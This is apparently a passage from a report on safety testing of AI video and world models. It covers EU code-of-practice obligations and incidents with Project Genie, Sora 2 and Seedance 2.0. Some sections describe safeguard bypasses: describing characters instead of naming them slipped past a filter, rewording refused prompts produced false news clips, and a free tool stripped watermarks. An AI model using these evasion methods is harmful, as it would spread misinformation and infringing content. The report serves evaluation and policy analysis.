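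Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also draw up their own list of other possible systemic risks, using incidents, near misses and information about similar models. The code's examples of these other risks include false content, intimate images made without consent and risks to public mental health.

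The pleading grandmother would fit under mental health and perhaps manipulation, though the code's entry on manipulation concerns attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market. A company could therefore consider the grandmother case, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk, and take no further steps under the code.

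The code does require open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but as part of analysing risks the company has already identified. The stated purpose is to understand each of those risks better. Campos and colleagues recommend a broader search for entirely new risks. A tester studying manipulation might well find something unrelated, but the code doesn't require a separate search with no particular risk in mind.

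After testing, signatories estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They can give a probability or just a label such as "moderate", so the code doesn't require calculations like those above. They must leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. If a risk is unacceptable, they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process, starting with identification.

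Outside testers get a larger role than most video developers have given them. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts. After release, they must also give some evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

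Whether any of this applies to a video model depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Leading video models probably qualify. But the code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk.

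The guidelines don't discuss world models as a category. Genie 4 produces video from a text description, and its characters speak, so it seems to meet the test for what a model generates. A model that only continued a game scene in response to key presses might not meet it. That model would be closer to a system trained only to play chess or video games, which is one of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules.

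According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to Veo 3, released in May 2025, but not to Genie 4. Developers of video and world models rarely publish how much computation they used, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

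## Problems that appeared after testing

Outsiders found serious problems in Project Genie, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 within about two weeks of getting access. Most of these problems were known harms, and each raises the question of which method should have caught it earlier.

| Problem | Who drew attention to it | How soon | Kind | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Genie: copies of Nintendo games | A journalist with early access | By launch day | Known | A fixed evaluation |
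| Sora 2: copyrighted characters | Users and journalists | In the first days | Known | A fixed evaluation |
| Sora 2: dead public figures | Their relatives | Within 11 days | Partly known, partly grey area | Forecasting who would be affected |
| Sora 2: false news clips | NewsGuard, which tracks false claims | After 14 days | Known | A fixed evaluation |
| Seedance 2.0: a voice from a photograph | A video creator | On the third day of open testing | Unforeseen | Trusted testers with well-known voices |

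### Nintendo's games in Project Genie

Google gave Verge journalist Jay Peters access to Project Genie shortly before it opened the app to subscribers on 29 January 2026, as Kotaku noted. In his article *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, Peters describes making worlds that closely resembled Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. The worlds had no goals or scores and the controls lagged badly, but the characters were easy to recognise.

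Project Genie blocked some of Peters's requests. He asked for a world like Kingdom Hearts, a game series with many Disney characters, and named Donald, Goofy and Jack Skellington, but the app blocked the prompt. When he described the characters without naming them, the app drew a preview picture in which they looked just like the originals, but it did not turn the picture into a world. Google therefore seems to have had at least two checks, one on the text and one later in the process. The later check did not run soon enough to stop the preview, which The Verge published.

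A complaint from Disney probably explains the difference. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Disney sent Google a letter in December 2025 demanding that it stop copying Disney's characters. Google's Gemini app still drew them on 13 and 23 December. It later began to refuse, but still drew Shrek, who belongs to another studio. The refusal messages referred to concerns from "third-party content providers", almost the same words that Peters later saw in Project Genie. If the letter led to both blocks, Google protected the company that complained but not similar companies.

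At launch, Diego Rivas and colleagues had listed only technical shortcomings, such as worlds that didn't follow the prompt closely and characters that were hard to control. In its launch video, Google told users they could "be any character", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Google releases Project Genie AI tool*. When Peters asked why he could copy Nintendo's games, Rivas replied that the prototype was "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that Google was monitoring its use and listening to feedback. Shortly before Peters published his article, the app stopped making worlds based on Super Mario 64. Other users posted worlds in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto, as Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* describes. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that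 rights holders were getting some clips removed.

Google already knew about this harm and had a filter and a refusal message for it, but they covered games unevenly. It could easily have checked which games they covered. Asking for each of the 100 best-known game series twice, once by name and once by description, would take a tester 3 hours and 20 minutes at a minute per session. Trusted testers had also had access to Genie 3 for up to six months. Google hasn't said why the problem remained at launch. Perhaps none of the testers tried to make a Mario game, or perhaps somebody reported it and Google launched anyway.

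When Peters's character jumped in the Zelda world, it opened a paraglider, a detail that surprised him and would have been harder to predict. He suspects the model learned this from the many online gameplay videos of the game. A check on the preview picture can't catch this, because the copying appears only when the user acts. Pete Lewin, a lawyer at the firm Wiggin, told GamesIndustry.biz that game worlds made by fans could one day compete with a company's own products, which is less of a danger with still pictures. A copyright test for a world model should therefore include typical moves from each game as well as its scenery.

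### Copyrighted characters and dead celebrities in Sora 2

When OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users immediately filled the app with other companies' characters. Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) describes a fascist SpongeBob SquarePants in the feed. About a week later, OpenAI had tightened its filters so much that users struggled to generate anything, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. Sora even refused some public-domain characters. The table of results OpenAI published at launch included a score for how much harmless content was allowed. That score presumably fell after the change, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new one.

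In December 2025 OpenAI agreed a three-year licence with Disney for more than 250 characters. A clip of one of those characters might have infringed copyright in October but be allowed under the licence. A filter that checks only the video can't distinguish the two cases, so the company also needs an up-to-date list of its agreements.

OpenAI required consent to use the likenesses of living celebrities but allowed videos of dead "historical figures", according to a spokesperson cited by Android Authority. EnterpriseAM reported that users made clips of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, being knocked down by wrestlers and attacked by a crocodile. It also reported that Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had spoken out on Instagram.

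In mid-October, OpenAI stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice King, objected. Fortune (2025) reported that the company saw free speech interests in depicting historical figures but accepted that families should ultimately have control. Estates could now ask OpenAI to exclude someone. OpenAI also tightened its rules on living people after pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* notes that Google had designed Veo 3 to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures, so OpenAI had a stricter example to consider before its own launch.

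Reasonable people can disagree about a respectful video of Martin Luther King Jr. giving a speech, for example in a history lesson, but far fewer would defend a video of Stephen Hawking being knocked out of his wheelchair as a joke. OpenAI had already named the use of likenesses without consent as a risk. Because the dead can't consent, the company had to decide whether anyone else could consent for them.

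If the policy allows historical figures, a test based on it will count a clip of Hawking as a correct result, so testing the filters harder would not have raised that question. A forecast that starts with the people affected, as Farsight encourages, would have been more useful, because anyone listing whom a video of Hawking might hurt would soon have thought of his children.

### NewsGuard's test of false news

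OpenAI had also named misleading videos as a risk, but its launch table included no measurements of them. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), two analysts at NewsGuard, measured them on 14 October 2025 and describe their method in *OpenAI's Sora*. They took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials, and typed each one into Sora as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two new wordings.

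Sora produced 11 of the 20 videos at the first attempt and, after rewording, five of the nine it had first refused, for a total of 16, or 80%. Most of the videos showed a news anchor reading the false claim. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including one of an election official in Moldova destroying ballots.

The 80% figure is rough because NewsGuard tested only 20 claims. If those were a random sample of false claims, the 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also didn't request videos of true stories or obvious fiction, so its test can't measure how many harmless videos a stricter filter would block.

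A filter often can't detect that a claim is false, especially a recent one, but it can detect a realistic news broadcast. Blocking invented broadcasts by default would have stopped many of NewsGuard's videos without fact-checking, though it would also have blocked some satire and film scenes.

The analysts needed at most 38 attempts, since 11 claims worked on the first try and the other nine took up to three tries each. Sora typically took less than five minutes per video, so generating them all took roughly three hours at most. OpenAI could have run a similar test before launch with false claims from early September.

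OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company adds visible watermarks and hidden data to its videos and acts when it detects misuse. But NewsGuard's analysts removed a watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool. Some viewers also ignore watermarks. NewsGuard found three Sora clips, supposedly of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters, that got millions of views with the watermark still on them.

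RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) summarises reports that outside researchers had made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares. It also mentions a civil rights group that blamed the spread of racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". OpenAI's filters had scored well on extremism and hate at launch. If the group was right, the problem was probably in how OpenAI defined hate, which that score doesn't measure.

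### What OpenAI changed

In November the campaign group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2. Its letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), accuses the company of a "reckless disregard for product safety". The group's summary of the letter calls for, before any public release, a transparent process that "provides guarantees against the profound social risks". Testing can't provide guarantees, so transparency is the more realistic demand. OpenAI could have published a score for misleading videos, and a low score would have warned outsiders before NewsGuard did.

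OpenAI kept Sora 2 available and continued to adjust its rules. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes the safeguards in place in March 2026. By then, users could upload photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had consented. OpenAI filtered the resulting videos more strictly than others, but a user who wants to humiliate a former partner would presumably also lie about consent. OpenAI also blocked music that imitated "living artists or existing works", so it is unclear whether a new song in a dead singer's style was allowed.

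The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. OpenAI's notice on the page gives no reason, so we can't infer that these problems caused the closure.

### A voice from a photograph

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 for testing on its Jimeng platform on 7 February 2026. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, a popular video creator who founded the outlet MediaStorm, posted a demonstration that he called "terrifying". Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model had used a single photograph to recreate his voice, his office and a view of him from behind. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that the voice was nearly identical to Pan's, although he had not supplied a recording.

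The operators of ByteDance's Jimeng announced the same day that users could no longer upload realistic photographs or videos of people as references. TechNode says this suspended a feature that turned faces into voices, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention voices. OpenAI took a similar step when it limited uploads to Sora 2. ByteDance also began asking users to record their own face and voice before making an avatar of themselves. The official launch followed on Thursday.

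The office is the best clue to how the model did this. A face gives some hints about a voice, such as the speaker's age, but no information about where someone works. Unless Pan's photograph showed his office, the model was probably trained on his videos and learned to associate his face with his voice and surroundings. Neither report confirms this. ByteDance could check by uploading photographs of consenting people who have never appeared in a public video. If the generated voices were no closer to those people's real voices than a stranger's would be, the model probably relied on Pan's videos to reproduce his voice.

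If so, people with many recordings online, such as presenters, teachers and streamers, are most at risk. Engineers who tested the model with their own selfies might not have noticed the problem. ByteDance would have had a much better chance of finding it if it had asked ten presenters to upload a photograph and listen to the result.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an outsider finding an unforeseen risk. A company that bans voice cloning would naturally test that rule with uploaded recordings, and few testers would think to try a silent photograph. Still, the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI's red teamers had already heard GPT-4o imitate users' voices, and a team that trains a model on pictures and sound together could have asked whether it would learn which voice belongs to which face.

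The evidence comes from one man's demonstration, and neither report measures how similar the voices were. ByteDance hasn't published its test records, so it may have already known about the problem. If it had, though, it would probably have restricted uploads before opening the test, since it did so quickly afterwards.

ByteDance dealt with the surprise within days, but a known harm caused a longer delay. *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) reports complaints from Hollywood organisations that Seedance 2.0 "blatantly" violated copyright and used actors' likenesses without permission. A month later, ByteDance suspended the model's global release because of the copyright disputes, according to *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (Caixin, 2026). The company later added the model to its video editor CapCut for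 paying users in many regions, including the United States (*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*).

### Genie 4 so far

No harmful session with Genie 4 seems to have made the news by early December 2026, less than three weeks after subscribers got access. Published criticism has mostly been about quality. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a user who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. That article appeared three days after Google announced the model, before subscribers could use it.

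Outsiders found the copied games in Project Genie by launch day and the voice problem in Seedance by the third day of testing. If Genie 4 had an equally obvious fault, somebody would probably have posted about it by now. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that its speaking characters are harmless. Most people can recognise Mario in a two-second clip, but a user whom a character has upset or manipulated may not see this as a fault in the model, or may not want to share it.

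Google may not be counting such sessions either. Hadsell and colleagues describe Genie 4's safeguards as consistent with Google's safety policies for its other models, but policies written for finished clips or text conversations may not cover everything a character with a face and a voice can do to a user.

### Learning from release

Developers often defend early releases as a way to learn. Google Labs, which hosts Project Genie, tells users that people must experience the technology "first hand so we can learn and improve it". It also warns that its protections have not eliminated the risks. Rivas told Peters that Google hoped to learn about uses "that we hadn't thought about".

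The Seedance case supports this defence. Another month of testing by staff might not have revealed the problem, which Pan found because his face and voice were all over the internet. ByteDance then changed the product before its official launch.

Public release is much harder to defend as a way of finding known harms. Google didn't need one to learn that people would ask for Mario, and OpenAI could have found out in an afternoon how readily Sora 2 made false news clips. Creative Bloq describes the approach as rushing out a tool "as an experiment" and removing things when people complain. It also suggests that companies may want the attention to help them negotiate deals with rights holders, though it offers little evidence beyond the timing of OpenAI's agreement with Disney.

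Many of the people harmed also never agreed to take part. Project Genie's users can read Google's warnings and decide whether to accept the risk, but Bernice King had not agreed to any risk when strangers began making videos of her father.

A developer can't ask everyone a user might depict for permission, and requiring it would prevent a lot of satire and history, but the developer can choose the default. OpenAI required living people to opt in before other users could put them in a Sora video. It chose an opt-out for the dead, so a family had to find out about the videos and then ask the company to stop them. King's estate could get OpenAI's attention quickly, but the family of a little-known actor might never hear about the videos.

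A developer can also learn from users while exposing fewer outsiders to harm. For the first few weeks, it could let early users make whatever the policy allows but keep the recordings inside the app. Google would still have learned that its users wanted Nintendo worlds, and fewer clips would have spread. Users should remain free to describe what they saw, and a few would film their screens anyway. The company would mainly lose publicity, since shared clips are free advertising.

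How much a company learns also depends on which sessions its staff can see. Trained reviewers look at some of what people do in Google Labs, but if users switch off their history, Google stops sending their new sessions for human review. This is a sensible privacy protection, but people doing something shameful have the most reason to use it, so the sessions reviewers see probably underrepresent misuse.

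### Which problems become public

These cases can't show how often testing fails, because developers seldom publish the problems they catch before release. Suppose one company's model has 50 serious problems and its testers catch 45, while another company's model has 10 and its testers catch five. The public sees five failures from each, although the first company caught 90% of its problems and the second only half.

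Public cases also tend to involve famous people, large companies and harms that fit into a short clip. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (OECD, 2025) relies on a news article and counts the videos of dead celebrities as an incident because their families were distressed. If a man makes a degrading video of a former partner and shows it only to his friends, journalists are unlikely to report it, so the database will probably not include it. Farsight and RiskLens also rely on recorded incidents, so they can miss such cases too.

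The five problems also don't include any slow harms. All of them came to light within about two weeks, when journalists were paying close attention. If a world model made some users more isolated over six months, there would be no single clip to post and no obvious day to report it.

This bias may also help explain why most problems on the list are known harms. NewsGuard tested for false claims because it specialises in them, and game journalists tried Nintendo's characters because they knew them well, but no specialists test for a harm that nobody has identified. News editors like novelty, which helped Pan's discovery spread, but they can only cover a new problem after someone notices it. Unforeseen risks therefore probably make up a larger share of the problems that reach users than of those reported in the news.
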